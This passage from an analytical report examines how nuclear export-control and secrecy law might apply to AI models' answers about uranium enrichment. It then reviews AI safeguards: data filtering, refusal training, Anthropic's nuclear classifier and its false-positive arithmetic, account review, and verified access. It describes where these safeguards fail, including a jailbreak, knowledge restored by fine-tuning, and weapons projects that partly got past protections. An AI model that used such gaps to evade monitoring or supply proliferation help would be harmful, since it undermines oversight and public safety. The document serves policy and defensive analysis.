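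Testing analysts on past cases would give a better measure. Researchers could give them only the images, trade records and publications available before a programme was discovered, let half the analysts use AI, and compare how early each group noticed something wrong. Repeating the test with newer tools would show how fast D grows and whether it moves in jumps. But current models' training data includes accounts of Iraq, Iran and Syria, so the researchers would have to disguise the cases or invent realistic ones.

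The growth of P is harder to observe. Allison and Herzog base their rates on the spread of 3D printing and satellite imagery, the pace of computer chips and the progress of AI models, none of which measures how well a state can hide a plant. Uplift trials would help a little, but being better at building a plant is different from being better at hiding it. Comparing covert programmes over several decades would give more direct evidence, by showing whether later ones needed fewer people or ran longer before anyone found them. Intelligence agencies probably have the best records of when each programme began and when the first clue appeared.

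Allison and Herzog check their figure of 0.05 for the rate of attempts against a count of four clandestine programmes uncovered since 1991, two of which began before then. The count leaves out any programme that nobody found. Correcting for those would require knowing the historical chance of detection, which is itself one of the model's assumptions.

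## Nuclear secrecy and export-control law applied to AI

Secrecy and export-control laws can deny a nuclear programme knowledge before there is anything for inspectors to detect. Legislators wrote nearly all of these laws for documents, machines and human experts. Applying one to a language model means deciding whether the law covers the model's answer, who counts as having passed the answer on, and whether an exemption for published information or basic research applies.

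### Restricted Data

The strictest American rule concerns Restricted Data, a category in the Atomic Energy Act. It covers all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of "special nuclear material" (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has removed from the category. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone creates it. For other American secrets, an official must decide to classify the information, and the government must own, produce or control it.

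Read literally, the definition of Restricted Data includes an AI model's answer, because it depends on the subject of the data and not on the author. The government has declassified a great deal of nuclear physics and reactor engineering, so most answers about the fuel cycle raise no problem. But parts of enrichment technology are still restricted, and the Department of Energy has applied the category to private research, as in 2001, when it classified information about an enrichment process that the Australian company Silex was developing.

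The Atomic Energy Act has no exemption for basic research, and publishing a fact does not by itself remove it from the category of Restricted Data. Giving Restricted Data to an American without a security clearance can be as unlawful as giving it to a foreigner. The main criminal provisions require intent to injure the United States or help a foreign country, or reason to believe that someone will use the data to do either. An AI company without cleared staff might not know that its model's answers contained Restricted Data, so it would be hard to convict. Its position would be weaker if government testers had warned it about those answers.

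### The Progressive case

The main court test of the Restricted Data category came in 1979, over an article about the hydrogen bomb that the journalist Howard Morland had written for *The Progressive*. He had used public sources and interviews, but no classified documents. The government asked a federal court in Wisconsin for a prior restraint, an order that stops publication in advance, which American courts almost never grant. The government argued that the article contained Restricted Data even though Morland had worked the material out independently.

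Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction against publishing the article. He accepted that nobody could build a bomb from it, but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster by steering it away from some approaches that don't work. Specialists would now call that uplift. Warren also weighed the harm to free speech if he wrongly stopped the article against the possibility that wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war.

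The injunction lasted about six months. In September 1979 a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had pieced together similar information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* published the article that November. No appeals court decided whether the injunction was constitutional.

United States v. Progressive (1979) is the nearest precedent for an AI model that assembles a secret from public facts, but it is a weak one. A single trial judge made a preliminary ruling about a finished article, which he could read beforehand. A chatbot writes each answer on request, so the government would have to seek an order against the model or the whole service. Courts have not settled whether free-speech law protects a chatbot's answers. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death, was not prepared at that early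 stage to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbots as speech. The end of the 1979 case also suggests a practical limit. Silencing one author achieved little once another had reached similar results from open sources, and an order against one AI company might also achieve little because several now offer comparable models.

### Part 810 and advice to foreigners

Most know-how about the fuel cycle is unclassified. Three American agencies share control over its export, according to *Nuclear Export Controls*, Stony Brook University's guide for its researchers. Broadly, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses nuclear equipment and material, the Department of Commerce handles dual-use items, and the Department of Energy controls technology and assistance.

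The Department of Energy's Part 810 rule is the most relevant to AI because it covers advice. *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2015), the rule's current text, defines assistance to include "instruction, skills, training, working knowledge, consulting services". The rule applies to anyone under American jurisdiction who "directly or indirectly" takes part in producing special nuclear material abroad. It also covers transfers of technology for conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication, reactors and reprocessing, but not for uranium mining and milling.

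A model's answer could easily amount to instruction or working knowledge. The exporter would most likely be the company that runs the model, since the rule binds "persons", meaning individuals, companies, institutions and their agents, and a model is none of these. The company may be exporting even if it sends nothing abroad, because giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export". Permanent residents and people with asylum do not count as foreign nationals for this purpose.

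The permission an exporter needs depends on the technology and the destination. For most reactor technology, the Department of Energy keeps a list of countries to which exports are "generally authorized", so the exporter only has to report them. The list changes with American policy, and the department added Thailand on 16 June 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *U.S. Quietly Clears Nuclear Tech Exports to Thailand* (2026). The department's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* states that exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology need a specific authorization from the Secretary of Energy whatever the destination, even a close ally.

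Part 810 exempts publicly available information and the results of "fundamental research", which covers basic and applied work that scientists ordinarily publish and share. The exemption does not cover proprietary research or industrial development. A model's private answer to one user is hard to describe as research intended for publication, though a university team using a model to write a paper would have a stronger claim to the exemption.

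The exemption for public information matters most for AI. In its guidance, the department responds to a company that wants to hold seminars for a foreign customer using only published material. The published material is exempt, but an "interpretation or analysis" of it that is not itself public may need authorization. A language model's output could fairly be described as this kind of analysis when someone asks it to combine several papers.

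The legal basis for that warning is weaker now. An earlier version of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities*, defined public information in a way that expressly excluded explanations and interpretations that were not themselves public. The 2015 revision dropped that definition, and the current one depends on whether information is generally accessible to the public without restriction. The point about analysis now depends on guidance, which uses the word "may". A company contesting a penalty could argue that the guidance goes beyond the rule's text. That argument is not especially strong, since an unpublished analysis is hard to call generally accessible.

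### The Commerce Department's rules

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover dual-use technology, including some with nuclear applications, but exempt published information and fundamental research. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* reproduces a passage that extends the exemption to work on its way to publication, such as a draft that a researcher sends to foreign co-authors, journal editors or conference organisers, but a chatbot's private answer is not a submission of that kind.

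Another part of these regulations depends more on the purpose of the help than on its content. Americans need a licence to knowingly support nuclear explosive projects in most foreign countries, even if the help involves no controlled technology. People count as knowing if they are aware of a high probability that they are supporting such a project, or if they deliberately avoid the facts. An AI company that saw clear signs of a weapons project in a conversation and let the conversation continue could therefore be liable, but one that had no reason for suspicion probably would not be.

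It is less clear who exports an answer from a hosted model, which runs on the company's servers and is reached over the internet. In a 2009 advisory opinion, the Commerce Department said that a business renting out computing capacity is not normally the exporter of data that customers produce with it. According to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), many AI developers similarly argue that the technology stays in the United States and that users should bear most of the duty to comply. National security officials increasingly regard access to an advanced model as itself a transfer. The comparison with rented computers is imperfect in the nuclear case because an AI company's model supplies some of the expertise that a cloud company's customer would have to bring.

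### Supplier guidelines and Resolution 1540

Other exporting countries have similar rules, largely because of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its guidelines define technology as the specific information required to develop, produce or use a listed item, including both technical data and technical assistance. A detailed answer from a model could meet that definition. The guidelines exempt information in the public domain and "basic scientific research", which means work without a specific practical aim. That is narrower than the American exemption for fundamental research, which includes applied work. The guidelines also encourage suppliers of enrichment plants to deliver them in a way that prevents the customer from copying them. An AI model that could explain the design choices behind such a plant would weaken this protection, even if no supplier had disclosed anything.

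Members of the group have to apply the guidelines through national law, so each government decides who counts as the exporter. The European Union's dual-use regulation counts making controlled technology available electronically to people outside the Union as an export. This definition fits a hosted model fairly well, but does not settle whether a company "makes available" an answer it did not know its model could give.

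United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004 after the exposure of the Khan network, requires all states to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to outlaw assistance with such attempts. States must also maintain effective export controls over related materials, a term that includes equipment and technology. In Resolution 2325, adopted in 2016, the Council added that states should, as appropriate, control "intangible" transfers of technology and access to information useful for such weapons, wording that easily covers an AI model's answer.

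Resolution 1540 places no duty directly on AI companies, and it does not define an exporter or exempt published information or research. Each state decides those details, and many have no controls that would cover a chatbot. The resolution mainly addresses non-state actors, which are very unlikely to produce their own fissile material. It can still help against a covert state programme, because the private brokers and companies that supply one are also non-state actors.

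### A worked example

Suppose an American company runs a general-purpose model on servers in the United States. A non-American engineer living abroad gives it published papers about enrichment, and the model combines them to reach a conclusion that appears in none of the papers and that enrichment companies keep confidential. Neither the engineer nor the American company has seen any secret documents.

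American export rules allow the papers to be sent abroad. If an employee of the company had written the same analysis for the engineer and kept it private, the Department of Energy's guidance suggests that the company would have needed a specific authorization. The need for authorization would be clearer still if the conclusion had come from an enrichment company's confidential files, because nobody could then argue that it was public.

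If a model had done the employee's work, the company could argue that the answer might be generally accessible because anyone with an account can ask for the same analysis. The objection is that the answer did not exist until the engineer asked for it, and that few other people would know what to ask or recognise the result. The company could also argue that it only provided a tool, because the engineer chose the papers and the purpose. The words "directly or indirectly" in Part 810 seem broad enough to defeat that argument, but Commerce's opinion on rented computers gives it some support. Finally, the company did not know what its model had written, which would probably protect it from criminal punishment, since that requires a wilful violation, but perhaps not from a civil penalty.

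If the conclusion concerns enrichment technology that is still classified, it is also Restricted Data under the government's theory in the 1979 case, even though all the information it was based on was public. The restrictions would then apply regardless of the engineer's nationality.

Small changes to the facts alter the result under Part 810, assuming in each case that the company counts as the exporter.

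| Change to the example | Result under Part 810 |
|---|---|
| The answer only repeats the published papers | Exempt |
| The subject is uranium mining | Outside the rule |
| The subject is commercial reactor design and the user is a company in France | Generally authorized, but the exporter must report it |
| The subject is enrichment and the user is a company in France | Needs a specific authorization |
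| The user is a foreign student in the United States without permanent residence | Treated as a transfer abroad |
| The user is an American citizen in the United States | Outside the rule, unless someone plans to pass the answer abroad |

An AI company would find it hard to comply with Part 810 even where the law is clear. The rule was written for exporters who know what they are sending, who will receive it, and the recipient's nationality. In 2015 the Department of Energy expected about 145 organisations to file a total of 463 reports and requests a year. A popular chatbot answers far more questions than that every minute, and the company running it often does not know a user's citizenship. The department offers advisory opinions on whether an activity is covered, normally within 30 days, so a developer could get an official view on a case like this one without waiting for a prosecution.

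### Export controls on two Anthropic models

The US government has already applied export controls to AI models, though for reasons unrelated to nuclear technology. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department issued a directive barring foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone, including Americans. AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) describes the directive as the government's most significant step yet to limit access to the most advanced models.

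*Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models* (Demir, 2026) reports that officials at first cited only a "national security threat". Reddie says the reason was cyber security. A researcher at Amazon had reported a jailbreak, or way around Fable 5's protections, that might let people use the model for cyber attacks. Anthropic replied that the same weakness affected models that had been on the market for months.

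Commerce relaxed the restriction on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 four days later. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases.

The episode matters for nuclear information because Commerce treated access to a hosted model as something that can require an export licence. Its letter of 26 June also mentioned deemed exports to foreign employees. Reddie notes that whether existing law supports that reading is still debatable. The government could try the same approach with a model that gave substantial help with enrichment. But this would block ordinary work along with dangerous uses, as it did here, because the licence requirement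 applied to the whole model. It would also do little about open-weight models, because nobody can practically contain their worldwide distribution once a developer has published them.

### AI laws that name nuclear weapons

Newer AI-specific laws place duties on the model's developer, regardless of who exported what. They mostly require disclosure.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. One such risk is that a model gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The law excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model.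 The conclusion in the worked example would not be excluded, because only the facts it was drawn from were public.

SB 53 is still poorly suited to the fuel cycle. Help with enrichment contributes to a weapon that a state might finish years later and never use, so the link to a single deadly incident is remote. The law also does not prohibit any particular model answer, so a developer could comply fully with SB 53 and still violate Part 810.

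New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also names nuclear weapons among the catastrophic harms it covers. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers of the most capable models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must always assess the risk that a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, including by making it much easier to develop or acquire "related weapons or materials". The word "materials" covers help with enrichment or reprocessing more clearly than the Californian wording does. Because the assessment is mandatory, signatories cannot leave out nuclear risk, as some companies' own safety frameworks now do. But, like Google DeepMind's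 2025 framework, the code groups all four kinds of weapon under one heading, so a developer might satisfy it with evidence mostly about biology.

### What governments and experts have agreed internationally

No international agreement deals specifically with what an AI model may reveal about the fuel cycle. In April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research institute in California, brought together more than 100 specialists from universities, governments, national laboratories and AI companies at Asilomar. In *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind the meeting: AI companies may be the first to notice a new capability, but they need weapons experts to judge whether it is dangerous.

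The conference's secretariat then adopted seven principles, set out in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026). Several are relevant to information about the fuel cycle. Under these principles, developers should assess before release whether a model lowers practical barriers to proliferation, and accept stronger oversight as the risk grows. People who use AI for monitoring should guard against disclosing sensitive nuclear information. Restrictions on dangerous capabilities should be combined with efforts to reduce states' reasons for wanting weapons. Kemp recommends a similar approach for centrifuges.

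The principles are not binding, and the secretariat adopted them without asking governments or companies to sign. They also don't define sensitive information or specify how much help would be too much, the points on which a developer most needs guidance. Berke and colleagues present them as a first statement, open to refinement.

The review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended on 22 May 2026 without a consensus outcome. In their Bulletin article, Herzog and colleagues note that "specific language on AI-related nuclear risks" disappeared from the final draft. The deleted text was about the control of existing weapons, so its removal does not show that states had discussed AI and proliferation and then backed away. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records that the first draft referred to keeping nuclear weapons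 under human control and to reducing risks from emerging technologies, such as interference with command systems.

Support for the passage on human control was unusually broad. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) names the Non-Aligned Movement, Switzerland and South Korea among those that endorsed some version of it. Russia objected that the passage was unnecessary. According to *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026), Russia was the only state to oppose it in the earlier drafts. A milder reference to discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies survived.

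A developer could not have learned from any of this wording how to handle questions about enrichment. In *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore*, written four months before the 2026 conference, Schiff and Ashtakala (2026) had already found that treaty debates about AI focused on command systems and gave little attention to nonproliferation or peaceful uses.

The deletion had no legal effect because the conference's president, Do Hung Viet, never put the final draft to a decision. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, attribute the lack of consensus mainly to a sentence about Iran, which the United States insisted on keeping and Iran refused to accept. The parties will hold their next preparatory meeting in 2028 and their next review conference in 2031.

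## Filters, data removal and verified access in AI systems

The law leaves AI developers largely free to decide how their models handle questions about enrichment and reprocessing. Developers can remove sensitive material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, run a classifier over conversations, review suspicious accounts, and reserve some abilities for users whose identity and work they have checked. Data removal and refusal training change the model itself, but the other measures work only while the developer runs the model on its own servers.

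### Removing material from training data

A language model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict text. If the developer removes documents on a subject before then, the model has little chance to learn about it.

At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*) used a small language model to score every training document for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They removed the high-scoring documents, trained a model on the rest, and compared it with one trained on the same number of unfiltered documents. Filtering lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the filter removed about a third of the model's above-chance accuracy. Performance on general knowledge, prose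 and code did not drop significantly.

The filter covered nuclear weapons, but the questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark did not, so the study cannot show how much nuclear knowledge the filter removed. Chen and colleagues checked the effect on harmless science most closely in chemistry and biology, so the effect on reactor physics is also unknown.

Chen and colleagues' results also suggest that testing a filter on artificial text may not show how well it works on real documents. The filter that did best on documents written by an AI model required too much computation to run on the whole collection, so they added it as a second check on documents flagged by a filter that required less. The combination slightly raised the trained model's score on dangerous questions. They suspect this happened because real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

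*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public test of data removal, though it dealt only with biology. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit group that builds open models, and the UK AI Security Institute trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). A keyword search flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list, about 8 percent of the main collection. The strict filter discarded all of them. A milder filter, used in the last part of training, let almost half of the flagged documents back in with the help of a classifier. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training.

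Anyone who always picked the longest answer on the standard biology test would score 46 percent, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and also had the models they were testing rate each answer separately. On that second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge was unaffected.

The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by further training the models on biology texts of the kind the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models whose protections the team had added after pretraining. Even training on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly undid those later protections, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

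A filtered model can still use information a user gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer in the conversation, the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's processing of a chosen subject, made them worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences worked in every test. O'Brien and colleagues note that a model adds little if users can find and read the dangerous document themselves. This is less reassuring for the fuel cycle, where a state might have papers from another field or an incomplete set of plans and want them explained.

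The models in the study were also weak by commercial standards, and multiple-choice questions test recall better than they test the ability to give practical help. Later work suggests that filtering is more effective in larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In the largest models, filtering slowed the learning of medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also used medicine, but went beyond filtering by suppressing the subject during pretraining. To catch up with an unfiltered model, the resulting model needed more than 20 times as much medical text as a model that had only been filtered.

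O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works for precise facts that occur in a small share of documents. Some details of enrichment technology fit that description, but governments and companies already keep most of them out of public text. A new enrichment programme would also need ordinary engineering knowledge, which is spread across millions of documents about other machines. A developer could not remove it without ruining the model for other users. The Frontier Model Forum calls the effectiveness of data filtering an open research question. *Position* (2026), a paper on the misuse of safety methods, raises the political objection that censors can use the same techniques to delete facts and viewpoints from a model.

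### Teaching a model to refuse

After pretraining, developers train a model to behave as an assistant. People or other AI models rate its answers, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. If the raters prefer a refusal when a user asks for help with a weapon, the model learns to refuse.

Refusal training requires few resources and takes effect in every conversation. It stops people who ask openly and give up when refused, which probably covers most people who are curious or careless. The knowledge remains in the model, however, and Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* accepts that a sufficiently determined attacker may still reach it. Whether the model refuses also depends mainly on what the conversation contains, and many questions that a fuel-cycle programme would ask are ordinary engineering questions that give no reason for refusal.

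Researchers have also tried to erase knowledge from a model after it has been trained, a method called unlearning. In most published tests, a little further training restores the knowledge, so unlearning is more like training a model to refuse than like removing the data before training.

Because refusals sometimes fail, developers add a separate check. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it introduced extra protections against the model's use for certain tasks in developing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It announced a classifier specifically for nuclear conversations that August.

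### The classifier that Anthropic built with NNSA

Anthropic and NNSA each needed information that the other could not share. Much of what NNSA knew about which questions should cause concern was classified, and Anthropic had promised privacy to the users whose real conversations NNSA needed.

Anthropic's staff could read NNSA's list of warning signs because of its classification level. To test the classifier, Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate more than 300 artificial ones, some concerning and some harmless, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, and NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process.

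In the test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, labelling 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that the classifier missed 5.2 percent of the harmful conversations. The article originally misreported these as harmless conversations labelled as harmful.

Anthropic then ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic, as an experimental addition to its other monitoring. Some of the company's own red-teamers, who did not know the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately worrying prompts in a routine test, and it flagged them. It also made mistakes that had not appeared in tests with artificial prompts. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second stage of review,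 which Anthropic calls hierarchical summarization, examines several flagged conversations together, and this extra context allowed it to recognise these as harmless.

How the classifier treats the fuel cycle is uncertain. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) gave conversations about building nuclear reactors as an example of what the classifier can block, whereas Anthropic counts nuclear energy as a harmless subject. Enrichment is used for both nuclear energy and weapons. NNSA's list of warning signs is secret, so outsiders cannot tell when a question about making reactor fuel counts as one.

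Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, considers the classifier moot if Claude never learned any nuclear secrets, but it could still help identify users with a weapons project.

### What the test figures imply

The three published rates reveal the mix of prompts in the test. If p is the share that were concerning, then:

0.948p + 1 × (1 − p) = 0.962

p = 0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73

About 73 percent of the prompts were therefore concerning. If there were 300 prompts, roughly 220 were concerning and 80 were harmless, and the classifier missed about 11 of the concerning ones.

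Eighty harmless prompts are too few to measure a low false-positive rate well. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no errors in 80 prompts is (1 − f)⁸⁰, which is still 5 percent when f is about 3.7 percent. A perfect score is therefore compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a classifier that wrongly flags up to one harmless conversation in 27. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 0.1 percent, Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 harmless prompts without an error.

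The false-positive rate matters so much because concerning conversations are far rarer in real use than in the test set. Suppose Claude's users hold a million conversations on nuclear subjects, of which 100 are concerning. If the classifier catches 94.8 percent of those, as it did in testing, and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest, it will produce about 95 true flags and 1,000 false ones. Only about one flag in 12 would be correct. The table shows how the result changes with the false-positive rate. The inputs are invented except for the detection rate and the 3.7 percent false-positive rate, which is the upper limit calculated above.

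| False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1% | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 3.7% | 95 | 37,000 | 0.3% |

This is why the second stage of review is valuable. Suppose it cleared 95 percent of the 1,000 false flags and wrongly cleared 5 percent of the true ones. That would leave 50 false flags and 90 true ones, so most of the cases that reached a person would be worth reading. These two percentages are also invented, because Anthropic has not published figures for the second stage.

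The estimate of 95 true flags is probably too high. It assumes that real concerning conversations look like the artificial ones, which Anthropic describes as clear examples, but engineers working for a covert programme would rarely write anything as obvious as a test prompt. Anthropic found that real traffic "proved more complex and surprising", although it says the classifier still performed well.

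### Reviewing flagged accounts

A flag is only useful if someone acts on it. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's threat intelligence team investigates suspicious activity, works out who is behind it where the evidence allows, bans the accounts, and uses what it learned to improve Anthropic's other protections.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas, including biology and conventional weapons but not nuclear technology. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, so the absence of a nuclear category is weak evidence that nobody tried to use Claude for nuclear work. The conventional weapons cases are the closest available guide to how a state or a militarily ambitious group uses a commercial model.

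In one case, a cell in northern Yemen was working on three weapons programmes, including a guided rocket and a ballistic missile. Its members used Claude in place of human software engineers. Anthropic's protections blocked many of their requests but not all. The cell test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Similar conversations about failed tests could help an enrichment programme learn faster.

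Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the cell had built simulation software that works without Claude. Account review nearly always comes after the model has given some help. The delay may matter less for enrichment than for a rocket, because enrichment takes years, which gives investigators more chances to notice the project, and if the help stops early, most of the work is still undone.

A whole account also reveals things that a single conversation does not. In another case, a buyer, apparently at a Moscow design bureau, was obtaining goods with military and civilian uses for Russian government and defence customers. Each request for a quotation or a list of suppliers looked mundane, and only the pattern of requests revealed the purpose. Much of the work of a covert enrichment programme would look equally mundane, so investigators would need to recognise a nuclear pattern as well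 as a military one.

Even experts may be unable to tell legitimate purposes from harmful ones. Volz reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (The New York Times) that Anthropic stopped several biology research projects on Claude without being able to establish whether they were legitimate. A nuclear reviewer with the same doubts would also have to risk either cutting off a genuine researcher or helping a weapons programme.

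### The cost to students and engineers

People with good reasons to ask about nuclear technology vastly outnumber people with bad ones, so they bear most of the burden of any restriction and could lose a lot of useful help. *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (2025) describes a workshop where researchers tried general-purpose models on their own problems. It found that the models could speed up research by letting people test ideas quickly and combine different fields. The models worked best when experts guided them and used them to supplement physics-based methods.

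Errors also accumulate for people who often ask about nuclear subjects. If 0.1 percent of harmless conversations were wrongly flagged, and errors were independent, a student who had 500 nuclear conversations during a degree would have about a 39 percent chance of at least one false flag. In practice, a student of reactor safety might never be flagged, while false flags would be more common for people whose questions most resemble misuse, such as a specialist in reprocessing or an analyst learning to detect secret enrichment for the IAEA.

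The harm from a mistaken flag depends on what the flag triggers. If it only leads to an automated second look, a student never notices. If it blocks the answer or closes the account, an engineer may lose hours of work or turn to another company's model with weaker protections. Anthropic's classifier began as a monitoring tool, which keeps this harm low.

The harm from refusals and data removal is harder to see, because nobody counts the questions that users stop asking or the mistakes a less knowledgeable model makes. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive weapons filter did harm mainly by making the model worse at chemistry and biology. A nuclear filter that is too strict would presumably make a model worse at nuclear engineering, including reactor safety.

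### Opening sensitive help to verified users

Verified access is an attempt to avoid this trade-off. The developer restricts a sensitive ability by default and opens it to people who have shown who they are and why they need it.

A developer can give approved users more access by relaxing refusals and classifiers for their accounts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest another method, in which every user gets a model trained on filtered data and only trusted users can connect it to a database of the missing documents. This would work because filtering doesn't stop a model from using information it is given, which is otherwise the main weakness of filtering.

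Developers can also build the restriction into the model. Training a separate filtered model for each group of users would be far too expensive for the largest models, so *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRAM, a method that needs only one training run. GRAM adds a small module to the model for each sensitive subject. The module learns from every training text on its subject, while the rest of the model learns from only some of them. Knowledge of the subject therefore collects in the module, which the developer can switch off for the public and leave on for approved users.

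Nuclear physics was one of four subjects in the main experiment, along with virology, cybersecurity and a rare programming language. The nuclear texts came from a US Department of Energy research repository and open scientific papers. Each subject had its own module, and the four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations. In a model with 800 million parameters, switching a module off removed knowledge of its subject about as well as leaving the texts out of training, and the model worked nearly as well as before on everything else.

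The experiment also touched on the problem of labelling sensitive documents, which is especially awkward for nuclear information because the people best qualified to do it are often not allowed to reveal which facts matter. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training texts, ordinary filtering largely failed. Filtered models still predicted text on the supposedly removed subjects as well as a normal model does after 85 percent of its training. Models trained with GRAM did only as well as a normal model after 60 percent, apparently because unlabelled texts on a subject also tended to train that subject's module.

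GRAM is far from ready for use. Roland and colleagues tested models of up to 5 billion parameters, small by today's standards, and measured how well they predicted text, not how well they helped anyone do a task. Their nuclear module held open physics that students need and that gives little direct help with enrichment. Anthropic, which took part in the research, has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. It also warns that some dual-use abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate. The ability to diagnose an unfamiliar machine is probably one of these.

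Existing restricted access to AI systems is mostly for fields other than nuclear engineering. Anthropic has tightly limited who can use its Mythos model because of fears about cyber attacks, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The company's risk report lists access controls among its protections against chemical and biological weapons. It is not clear that any developer offers an equivalent for nuclear engineers. One reason may be that the main safety policies now give nuclear risk less prominence, and a developer has little need to arrange special access for specialists if it has not restricted the public's access.

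A verified access scheme for nuclear work would reduce false flags, and it could also let an American company learn its users' citizenship, which the company needs to know to comply with the Part 810 rule. The company could then offer help with commercial reactors to engineers in generally authorized countries, and limit help with enrichment and reprocessing to cases with a specific authorization.

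Identity checks can keep out amateurs and people who lie about their jobs, but they would do less against the user of most concern, a state that is hedging. Such a state employs genuine nuclear engineers in civil institutes, and checking their names and employers can't show whether it will build weapons, which it may not have decided yet. A developer could also set conditions for each country, such as having an Additional Protocol in force. Access would then depend on the judgement of inspectors, who know more about a state's nuclear programme than an AI company can.

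### Models that anyone can download

Once a user has downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can enforce verified access, classifiers or account review on it, and the user can easily remove its refusals with further training. The model still lacks any information it never learned, unless someone teaches it. Removing sensitive material from the training data is therefore the main protection a developer can build into an open-weight model, and the resistance to retraining that O'Brien and colleagues measured matters most for these models.

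Open-weight models are good enough for serious military work. In one of Anthropic's conventional weapons cases, a researcher in China who was designing electronic warfare software used Claude alongside a model running on an internal network. Closing the Claude account did not end the researcher's access to the other model. O'Brien and colleagues estimated in 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by six to twelve months, so restricting a hosted model delays access to a given level of ability more than it prevents it.

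How long data removal keeps knowledge out of a model depends on who is trying to restore it. O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle may be getting good material for retraining, and note that the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity texts and questions for the standard benchmark cost over $200,000 to produce. A state could easily afford that, but it might have trouble finding people to write accurate texts about enrichment, because a new programme lacks those experts. A state that already had such texts could give them to the model in a conversation, and would need the model's help less.

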